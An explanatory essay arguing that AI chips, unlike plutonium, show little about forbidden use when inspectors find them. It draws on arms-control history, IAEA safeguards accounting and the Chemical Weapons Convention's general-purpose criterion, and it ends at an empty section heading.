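# Why an AI chip, unlike plutonium, is not evidence of danger in itself

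## Danger in the object and danger in its use

Plutonium is a metal that can form the explosive core of a nuclear weapon. An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Writers on AI policy often compare the two because a government that wanted to limit dangerous AI would need something physical to count, and chips are the obvious candidate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them propose controlling the supply of advanced chips much as states control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, take a great deal of capital to produce, come in quantities that inspectors can measure, and are made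 by few producers. It adds that nuclear material, unlike chips, is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a border.

The comparison between AI chips and plutonium looks weaker when an inspector finds one or the other. Suppose an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory finds a particle of separated plutonium on the cloth. Plutonium forms in a reactor, mixed into the used fuel, and someone has to dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically to separate it. The particle therefore shows that someone has done this, in that building or somewhere connected with it.

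Suppose the inspector finds a hall of 10,000 AI chips running in racks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the electricity demand of such a hall at about 10 megawatts, if its chips match Nvidia's H100, and cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size. The inspector can tell that the owner has money, a power supply and the means to do an enormous amount of computation, but not which computations the chips are running. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the inspector would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computation from prohibited computation.

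Chemical safety has terms for part of this difference. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* (2024) distinguishes hazard, which comes from a substance's own properties, such as its capacity to burn or corrode, from risk, which also depends on how and in what concentration someone is exposed to it. The agency expresses risk as hazard times exposure. Acid in a sealed drum is as hazardous as acid on someone's hand, but it poses much less risk.

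Intrinsic hazard is danger that comes from an object's own properties, regardless of who holds it or why. Plutonium has a high intrinsic hazard because it is toxic and fissile in anyone's hands. Use-dependent hazard arises from only some of the things people can do with an object, and almost all of an AI chip's hazard is of this kind. A technician can stand beside 10,000 chips for a year without receiving a dose of radiation or poison from them. For a chip, the first factor in the agency's formula has no value until somebody chooses a program to run, and that value may change with the next program.

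### What an AI chip computes

Nearly all of an AI model's computation is multiplication and addition. The model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids called matrices. To process a sentence or a picture, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, treats a deep learning model as in effect a series of matrix multiplications.

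Matrix multiplication repeats one small step. Each entry of the result comes from a row of one matrix and a column of the other. If the row is (2, 5) and the column is (3, 1), the entry is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second: 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. No entry depends on any other, so a machine with thousands of multipliers can compute thousands of entries at once, while an ordinary central processor would compute them more or less in sequence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *AI Chips* that AI chips get much of their advantage from this parallel work, along with low precision (fewer digits per number) and faster access to memory. An ordinary processor can still do the job, but CSET estimates that the cost is tens to thousands of times higher.

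Google's AI chip, the TPU, has an especially simple design. *How to Think About TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a matrix-multiplying unit attached to a stack of fast memory. The chip copies a block of weights and a block of inputs from memory, passes them through a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers and copies the result back, while the next block is loading. One version, the TPU v5p, performs about 460 trillion operations a second. Matrix multiplication suits this design because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. To multiply two matrices of n rows and n columns, the chip fetches on the order of n² numbers and performs on the order of n³ operations, so it spends most of its time calculating.

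This procedure works the same way whatever the numbers stand for. A graphics program rotates a scene by multiplying the coordinates of every corner by a small matrix. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and updates each cell from its neighbours with the same kind of arithmetic, though usually with more digits per number than AI needs. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for drawing pictures. They proved good at AI because, according to the course slides of Stanford CS149 (2025), high-performance AI models do work that resembles the multiplication of dense matrices, and GPUs have abundant arithmetic capacity. The same slides rate circuits that can do only one task as far more efficient than GPUs. An inspector could learn a lot from finding a chip of that sort. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points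 out that many AI chips are general processors that can perform a range of AI activities, which is part of what makes an agreement about AI hard to verify.

The most important distinction for AI policy is between training and inference. Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating the process a very large number of times. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. It only runs inputs forward through the model and does not change the weights. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty,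 would allow existing chat services and ban large-scale training, so whether a chip's use was legal would depend on its workload, meaning the computation it is carrying out at a given time.

A resource is fungible if its owner can switch it from one use to another at little cost and without visible change. Cloud companies try to make their chips fungible because idle chips lose money. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described its data centres as "a fungible fleet" for every stage of AI work, from pre-training to inference, as well as for recommendation engines, databases and streaming (Microsoft, 2025). He was describing the whole fleet, including ordinary processors, so his remark does not prove that any given rack can do all of these things.

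A count of a company's chips does not show how the company uses them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, measured by peak operations per second. Over that year, OpenAI split its computing roughly equally between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development had taken the larger share. The fleet roughly quadrupled in the meantime, so new chips may account for the shift, and perhaps few old ones were reassigned. Epoch AI worked out the split from reported figures, whereas a count of every chip would have given only the total.

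### What a find is worth as evidence

A marker is an observable property that an inspector takes as evidence of a forbidden activity. Its worth depends on how often inspectors would see it if the activity were going on, and on how often they would see it anyway. The likelihood ratio divides the one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = P(find, if the activity is present) ÷ P(find, if the activity is absent)

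*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, notes that the statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. The paper emphasizes the ratio's denominator. As innocent explanations become more common, the ratio falls towards 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence, however often someone repeats it. An inspector multiplies the odds before the find by the ratio to get the odds after it.

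An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between finding plutonium and finding an AI chip. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 sites have secretly separated plutonium. Inspectors find a plutonium particle with probability 0.9 at a site where separation took place and 0.001 at a site where it did not, perhaps because of a contaminated glove. A particle is therefore 900 times as likely to be found at a site with separation as at one without. On average, inspectors would find particles at 900 sites with separation and 99 without, so finding one raises the probability of separation from 1% to 900 out of 999, or about 90%.

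If the 100,000 sites are instead AI data centres, of which 1,000 are carrying out forbidden training, inspectors will find AI chips in all 1,000 and in the other 99,000 too. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1, so finding chips at a site leaves the odds of forbidden training there at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%.

That ratio of 1 holds among data centres. Among buildings in general, AI chips or their cooling plant are quite informative, and people use them to find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images, recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. So inspectors have a decent way to find a large site that nobody has tried to hide. Most ways of finding a site do not help them learn what goes on inside it.

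The size of a data centre is some evidence of how it is used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every forbidden training run needs a hall of 10,000 chips and that only one permitted data centre in twenty is that large. Finding such a hall then has a ratio of 20 and raises the probability of forbidden training from 1% to about 17%, which may be enough to decide where to look next. It is hard to learn much more from outside, because power draw, cooling equipment and floor area all depend on the number of chips, so an inspector who records all three has mostly measured the same thing three times. *Phantom Evidence* makes the general point that positive results with a common source count for far fewer independent ones. Power draw also does not distinguish AI from other uses. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills and 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States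 as customers whose steady demand would look similar from a utility company's perspective.

Plutonium's ratio of 900 also depends on the comparison being made, which is between sites that separated plutonium and sites that did not. Some states have separated plutonium openly for civilian energy programmes. Inspectors will find plutonium at a declared plant of this kind whether or not it secretly serves a weapons programme, so for that question the ratio falls to 1, as it does for the chips.

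### Distinguishability and integration

Arms control has faced this difficulty with many technologies. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to explain when it makes arms control fail. They observe that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so calling one "dual-use" explains very little. They grade technologies on two dimensions instead.

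Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical properties, how separate military and civilian development are, how military and civilian users deploy the finished product, and how fast an owner could convert one use into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which depends on how many tasks it performs and how cheaply users can adopt it. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing will also see much else, so states become reluctant to admit inspectors.

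Vaynman and Volpe then examined all 24 technologies that, by their rules, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so the data set has 29 episodes, which fall into four groups.

| Military use is | Technology is | Main obstacle to a treaty | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to distinguish | niche | little, as far as technology goes | 2 | US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s; the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 |
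| hard to distinguish | niche | detecting violations | 6 | intrusive inspections, as with nuclear plants, or narrow bans, as with the use of poison gas in 1925 |
| easy to distinguish | widely used | secrets that inspectors might see | 16 | limits that states checked with their own intelligence, as with battleships in 1922, or with restricted inspections |
| hard to distinguish | widely used | detection and secrecy together | 5 | no treaty on drones or cyber weapons; a biological weapons ban with serious verification problems |

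Rockets show the mechanism best because they moved from one group to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and pads, so the Americans asked for on-site inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and agreements followed. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Early ones had recognisable purposes, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement.

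The evidence is limited. The most favourable group contains only two episodes, Vaynman and Volpe graded the episodes for their own theory, and superpower politics was changing over the same years. They count several episodes, including hypersonic vehicles and early firearms, as neither supporting nor contradicting the theory. The rocket and satellite cases at least support their claim that, other things being equal, technology makes a treaty easier or harder.

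Vaynman and Volpe class the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, which complicates any simple contrast between plutonium and chips. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and they call a large stockpile of plutonium "agnostic" between the two. They quote an American official who said in 1967 that a government could often locate a foreign nuclear facility by its own means, but usually could not determine what went on inside without inspection. The same could be said of data centres today.

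Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspection was acceptable because nuclear technology is niche. It makes electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes, and is largely separate from other industry and the army. West German officials who objected to inspections in 1967 worried about industrial espionage in nuclear technology, and Vaynman and Volpe found no mention of wider military secrets. The physical traces that plutonium leaves help inspectors once they are inside, but on this reading they are not why states let inspectors in.

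AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe discuss it in their conclusion. They expect its military and civilian uses to be hard to distinguish and AI itself to be widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". Signs of a military purpose would lie deep in the code, and a state that showed its code to inspectors might reveal secrets about other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI rather than whether they possess it, but concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

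This forecast concerns military applications of AI, not chips. A brief entry in the appendix grades semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but leaves both out of the data set because neither is a weapon in itself. According to the appendix, including them would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is, since states had shown no serious interest in limiting them and the lack of treaties therefore proved little. Interest in such limits has since grown, at least among researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements, most of which rely on controlling chips.

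Others who draw on arms control are less pessimistic. Hatz reports Baker's (2023) argument that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons, if it concentrates on hardware and the methods are ready in time. Hatz also reports that Hickey (2024) concluded from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that engineers should work to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. The history of rockets gives this some support, since missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart within a decade, but that happened because they had different jobs. The different demands of training and inference are likewise making chip designs diverge a little, and manufacturers already sell chips optimised for inference. Scher and Thiergart judge that such chips would have to become much worse at training before an inspector could rely on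 the difference.

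## How much of plutonium's danger lies in the material

Plutonium stays radioactive and fissile whether its owner means to make reactor fuel or bombs. An owner who wants only electricity still has to prevent people from inhaling plutonium dust and guard the material against theft. Inspectors can therefore do a good deal about plutonium without asking what it is for, although they have never been able to rely on its physical properties alone.

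### One cause for the hazard and the signature

A plutonium nucleus contains 94 protons, which repel one another, and the force that holds the nucleus together is only slightly stronger than that repulsion. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, forms of the element whose nuclei contain different numbers of neutrons. When a neutron hits a nucleus of plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers prefer, the nucleus usually splits. This split, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactor operators keep this chain reaction steady, but in a weapon it grows explosively.

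Plutonium nuclei also break down on their own. Most eject an alpha particle, a clump of two protons and two neutrons, and many give off gamma rays, which resemble X-rays. Now and then a nucleus splits without being hit by a neutron and releases neutrons. Alpha particles cannot get through skin, so they pose little danger to a person standing beside a sealed piece of plutonium. Inhaled plutonium dust is far more dangerous because it can stay in the body for years while the alpha particles deposit their energy in the tissue around it.

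An inspector can measure the plutonium in an ordinary container without opening it, because gamma rays and neutrons pass through the wall. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can identify plutonium and estimate its mixture of isotopes. A nucleus that splits releases several neutrons at almost the same instant, and an instrument can tell these bunches from stray neutrons, which mostly arrive singly. The inspector can then calculate the amount of plutonium from the mixture of isotopes and the rate of fission.

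A laboratory needs very little plutonium to detect it. A table of nuclear properties from the US National Academies puts the half-life of plutonium-239, the time in which half of any sample decays, at about 24,000 years. Even at that rate, a microgram, which is a barely visible speck, contains about 2.5 million billion atoms, and roughly 2,300 of them decay every second. The owner cannot stop the decay by dissolving, heating or relabelling the plutonium, whereas the owner of a data centre can switch the chips off. A smuggler can still reduce the radiation that reaches a detector by using lead, which absorbs gamma rays, and water or plastic, which slow neutrons. The radiation also weakens with distance, so detectors work at a gate or on a laboratory bench but not from orbit.

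Plutonium's strong signal is also partly luck. A heavy, strained nucleus explains both the hazard and the radiation, but a more hazardous material does not necessarily emit more radiation. By the National Academies' figures, a kilogram of plutonium-238 emits about 2.7 million neutrons a second from spontaneous fission, while a kilogram of uranium-235 emits about one every three seconds. Yet uranium-235 was the explosive in the Hiroshima bomb, and international rules do not list nearly pure plutonium-238 as weapons material.

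### What the safeguards definitions count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material to check that states are not turning it into weapons, work it calls safeguards. Its safeguards glossary defines direct-use material as nuclear material that someone could make into a nuclear explosive without further enriching or transmuting it (changing it into another isotope or element in a reactor). Plutonium containing less than 80% plutonium-238 qualifies, whether it is pure metal, part of a chemical compound or still inside used fuel.

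The agency also sets a significant quantity for each material, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which as metal would fill less than half a litre. The figure allows for losses in manufacture and is not a critical mass. The agency separately estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into finished metal components.

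| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in unused reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Everything in the table follows from the material's composition, form and amount. An 8 kg stock of plutonium in unused fuel is one significant quantity, whether it belongs to a power company or to a ministry that secretly wants a bomb. When the agency plans its inspections of a country, it works out the technically plausible ways that country could acquire weapons material. According to the agency's glossary, this analysis involves no judgement about whether the country intends to follow any of them.

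The glossary gives no reason for the 80% exclusion, but the usual explanation is heat. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of only 88 years and gives off 560 watts per kilogram, according to the National Academies, so 8 kg of it would produce about as much heat as two electric kettles. The exclusion reflects a practical difficulty, since the National Academies count plutonium-238 among the isotopes that could in principle explode. If a batch in storage starts as 85% plutonium-238 and 15% plutonium-239, the plutonium-238 decays so much faster that its share falls below 80% after about 44 years. The batch then becomes direct-use material, even though its owner has done nothing to it and may have no new plans for it.

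States also had some say in which materials are safeguarded. The IAEA collects information on separated neptunium and americium because they might be used in an explosive, but its founding statute doesn't list either as a material to be safeguarded. In 1999 the agency's board judged that neptunium posed a much lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time.

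### The hope of denaturing

If plutonium's danger lies in its composition, changing the composition might remove the danger. The U.S. Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, brought this hope into public debate.

The consultants concluded that if nations could run plutonium-producing reactors on a promise to use the plutonium only for power, no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion to weapons. They proposed instead that an international agency should own and run every activity they considered intrinsically dangerous, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. Anyone else who built a plutonium reactor would be breaking the law whatever their purpose, and construction alone would be "a plain and simple danger signal".

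The law would have made that signal clear. A plutonium reactor works the same way whether or not nations may own one. Under the monopoly, however, no nation would have had an innocent reason to own one, so finding one in national hands would have been very strong evidence of bad intent. Plutonium's properties made the rule worth having and easier to enforce, but they could not by themselves make possession proof of bad intent.

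A complete monopoly would have shut nations and companies out of atomic power, and the consultants wanted to leave them some room. Denaturing was meant to do this by mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element that would spoil it for explosives but leave it useful in a reactor. Isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions, so a thief could not remove the unwanted one chemically and would need an isotope separation plant. The consultants estimated that someone who seized the material from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, so they were willing to let nations and private firms run these reactors under modest supervision.

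They acknowledged that technical advances that did not seem impossible in principle might one day make denatured material usable in weapons, and that the line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant review. Denatured fuel also could not make the whole industry safe, because the fuel had to be produced first. They estimated that for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, a dangerous one would have to generate about another kilowatt.

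Press coverage left out much of this caution. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and took the plan to mean that the harmless material would circulate freely. The State Department had to respond within two weeks. Its press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), contained a statement by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had also been one of the consultants.

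The scientists denied that a system of control could be safe if it relied on denaturing alone. They said that denaturing some materials would make a weapon much less effective without ruling it out. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or months if a plant already existed. An inspector who found denatured fuel at one site would therefore still need to know whether there was a separation plant elsewhere. But the scientists did expect denaturing to help as part of a wider system of control.

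### Reactor-grade plutonium

Power reactors alter plutonium in a similar way without anyone intending it. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240 or a heavier isotope. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes weapons-grade plutonium as more than 93% plutonium-239, and reactor-grade as roughly 76% plutonium-239 and 24% plutonium-240. Specialists have argued since at least the early 1960s about whether this difference offers any protection.

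Those who consider reactor-grade plutonium dangerous say that it can be made into a weapon, if less conveniently. *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* states that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a nuclear weapon, though some are less efficient than others. CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, reproduces the text, which appears to come from a 1997 US Energy Department assessment. The National Academies' table also supports this view. Plutonium-240 is not strictly fissile, since slow neutrons do not readily split it, but it can still sustain an explosive chain reaction. The United States has also disclosed that in 1962 it successfully tested a device containing what it called reactor-grade plutonium.

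Sceptics reply that even if such a weapon is possible, it may be a poor choice. They often argue that plutonium-240 releases so many neutrons that it could start the chain reaction too early. The extra heat and radiation also make the material harder to handle. In *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the physicist Alexander DeVolpi reports that some knowledgeable people who have studied the public data think the danger is "over-hyped". He stresses that the dispute is hard to settle because governments classify the information that would decide it. For example, the US government has not published the exact mixture of isotopes used in the 1962 test, and in those years "reactor-grade" covered material with less plutonium-240 than a modern power reactor produces.

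Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Public evidence suggests that it is physically and technically possible to make a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium. Whether a government would want to do so depends on its alternatives, and states with nuclear arsenals have relied mainly on weapons-grade plutonium. The IAEA doesn't have to settle what a government would prefer, because its significant quantity is based on whether the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can be excluded. It therefore applies the same 8 kg threshold to both grades.

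Inspectors can also use the grade as a record of how the plutonium was made. Companies selling electricity try to leave fuel in the reactor for as long as they can, which produces a lot of plutonium-240. A high share of plutonium-239 therefore suggests that the operator took the fuel out early. This does not prove a weapons programme, because there are innocent reasons to remove fuel early, such as a leaking fuel rod or a research reactor's schedule. An AI chip's silicon holds no comparable record of the programs it has run.

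### Civil plutonium and the American surplus

Some owners of plutonium have ordinary reasons for wanting it. Fuel makers can blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to produce mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, which some reactors use to generate electricity. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) names France, Japan and Russia as countries with such reactors. The economics are doubtful. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, told Kovac that the French government subsidises the process and that Japan has spent billions of dollars on an effort that has yet to start operating. A state may still be sincere in holding plutonium for MOX, but the IAEA classes the fuel as direct-use material regardless of the state's intentions.

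Spacecraft use plutonium for its heat. Engineers build generators that turn the heat from plutonium-238 oxide into electricity, which keeps a probe running for decades where sunlight is too weak for solar panels. The two Voyager probes have drawn their power from such generators since 1977, and the Perseverance rover on Mars carries one with 4.8 kg of plutonium oxide. Plutonium-238 is intensely radioactive and useful as a heat source because of its short half-life, which also keeps the isotope off the direct-use list when it is pure enough.

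The United States is now trying to move weapons plutonium into civil use. Its earlier policy was to dilute the surplus and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop, except where the government owed a legal duty to South Carolina, and to develop the material as a domestic source of fuel. In October the department invited companies to apply for up to 19 tonnes, as Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, reported from the *Financial Times*. *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) reports that negotiations over nearly 20 tonnes began on 27 May 2026 with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear.

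If the deals go through, the government will for the first time have made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in "Advanced Negotiations" to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026). Senator Ed Markey, who has asked the president to cancel the plan, estimates that the material would be enough for about 2,000 bombs, according to Alaska Native News' *Markey Demands Trump Cancel Plan to Give Private Companies Enough Plutonium* (2026). By the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per significant quantity, 19.7 tonnes comes to a similar number, about 2,460.

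Opponents can object to the five companies holding plutonium without accusing them of wanting a bomb. Roecker says that obtaining enough material is the hardest step towards a nuclear weapon, and that the United States has probably spent billions of dollars removing such material from countries that did not need it. Ordinary American reactor fuel, by contrast, contains only about 5% uranium-235 and would be extremely difficult to turn into a weapon. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power plant systems at New York University, told Kovac that he was not convinced start-ups could store plutonium properly. The Energy Department replies that applicants must submit plans for security, storage and transport, and it promises continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

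On 8 September 2026, the South Carolina Environmental Law Project sent the government a formal demand for a public environmental review on behalf of two campaign groups and a resident near the Savannah River nuclear site. nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Both sides in these arguments take the companies' purpose as given and disagree about guards, buildings and procedures, which suggests that the danger does not come from the purpose.

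### Where the rules do ask about use

Most states that have renounced nuclear weapons accept inspections under a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). It covers all relevant nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control. In the United States, a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the agency instead chooses what to inspect from a list of facilities that the government offers. Surplus American plutonium therefore does not come under the standard rules simply because a company plans to burn it.

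Several clauses of INFCIRC/153 take into account how material is used. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards gram quantities of material that serve as sensors in instruments, as well as material in non-nuclear work, such as making alloys or ceramics, if the material is recoverable. Other exemptions depend on composition or amount. The same list allows an exemption for plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, regardless of its use, and another clause lets a state exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent without specifying a use. If the owner stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards must resume.

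Paragraph 14 gives the holder's purpose much more weight. A treaty promise not to build nuclear explosives does not rule out other military uses, the main example being submarine reactors. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for such a use if it tells the agency what the activity is and promises not to make explosives with the material while it is withdrawn. It must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but it need not reveal classified details of the activity. Inspectors then rely on the state's reports and its promise for material they would normally measure. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

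Elsewhere the agreement spares inspectors the question of purpose. Its stated objective is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds 8 kg missing does not have to show that anybody is building a bomb. The main method is bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

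A store that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 517 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. This accounting works because plutonium is lost naturally only through decay, in small and predictable amounts, but every figure in it has some measurement error. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, an error of half a per cent is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. A thief who took small amounts over time could stay within that margin, which is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras. Under the agreement, inspectors are to report the missing amount along with the limits of accuracy. If the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, its board may report the state to the United Nations without having established a motive.

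The bookkeeping helps because a bomb maker generally has to move plutonium from where inspectors expect it to be, whereas chips can switch to forbidden work without leaving their racks. A reactor can also be misused without being moved. In an example the IAEA gives, an operator puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it and takes it out. The reactor is still there and may still be generating power. But the operator now has new plutonium, and if the agency discovers it, it can treat that as a violation before anyone has explained what the plutonium was for.

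## Chlorine and a treaty that bans purposes

Unlike undeclared plutonium, chlorine is not evidence of a violation, because nearly every country has it and needs it. Chlorine gas damages the lungs, and the German army killed soldiers with it at Ypres in 1915. Water works also use it to kill bacteria, and factories use it to make PVC plastic, solvents and medicines. Chlorine is hazardous in itself, since a leaking cylinder injures anyone beside it, but whether the cylinder is a weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

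The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states that came into force in 1997, makes that intention part of the law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the treaty.

### The general-purpose criterion

Article II of the convention, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. All toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, it allows the treaty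 to cover toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet. The treaty also covers chlorine, which becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare.

Article II then lists four kinds of permitted purpose: peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military activity that does not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. The third allows an army to chlorinate its soldiers' drinking water, so even a chlorine cylinder on a military base is not a violation in itself.

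Whether tear gas is lawful depends on its purpose. Police may use riot control agents, and 137 member states had declared that they held them at the end of 2024. Article I, as the non-profit NTI reproduces it, forbids members to use the same agents as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) describes a visit to Ukraine after an incident near the front line. Ukraine handed over a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench, and two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in them. CS would have been lawful in a police store, but its presence in a trench pointed to a violation. The laboratory results could not show who had thrown the grenade.

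The test of types and quantities gives an inspector something to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water works treats 100,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds 2 grams of chlorine to each. It needs 200 kg a day, or 73 tonnes a year, so a one-tonne cylinder lasts five days. A store of 20 cylinders is a 100-day reserve, which a cautious manager might keep. A store of 2,000 would last 27 years and would need another explanation. Sulfur mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, would fail the test of type in any quantity, because no water works has a use for it. The test is much weaker against small diversions. If the army took one cylinder, the loss would be 1.4% of the year's consumption, and a slightly generous estimate of the plant's needs would hide it.

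The definition also covers some objects because of their design. Munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people by releasing toxic chemicals are chemical weapons even when they are empty, and so is equipment specifically designed for use with them. A bomb built to release chlorine has practically no innocent explanation, unlike a cylinder of chlorine, which usually does. The same article counts a building as a chemical weapons production facility if anyone has used it to fill chemical weapons, so an ordinary hangar can become one without any structural change.

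### Why chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists

The convention also lists specific chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, summarises the criteria. Schedule 1 is for toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as sulfur mustard and the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant legitimate uses, and industry makes them in bulk.

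Chlorine is not on Schedule 3, although it seems to fit the criteria. Armies have used it as a weapon, and industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year. Phosgene, another lung-damaging gas from the First World War that plastics makers now use, is on the schedule. But meeting the criteria does not add a chemical automatically. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the convention, presents them only as considerations that states must take into account. The usual explanation for leaving chlorine out is that too many plants make it and too many customers buy it for the declarations to be manageable.

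The records for scheduled chemicals make this explanation plausible. For 2023, 124 member states declared taking part in transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals, which totalled about 569,000 tonnes. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, or about 70%. Plutonium inspectors, by contrast, worry about a gap of 8 kg. Chemical records with so many discrepancies could hardly track every cylinder of chlorine.

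Chlorine is not on the schedules, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification, while the ban on chemical weapons covers every toxic chemical. The convention therefore bans far more than its inspectors routinely check.

### Inspecting plants that could make weapons

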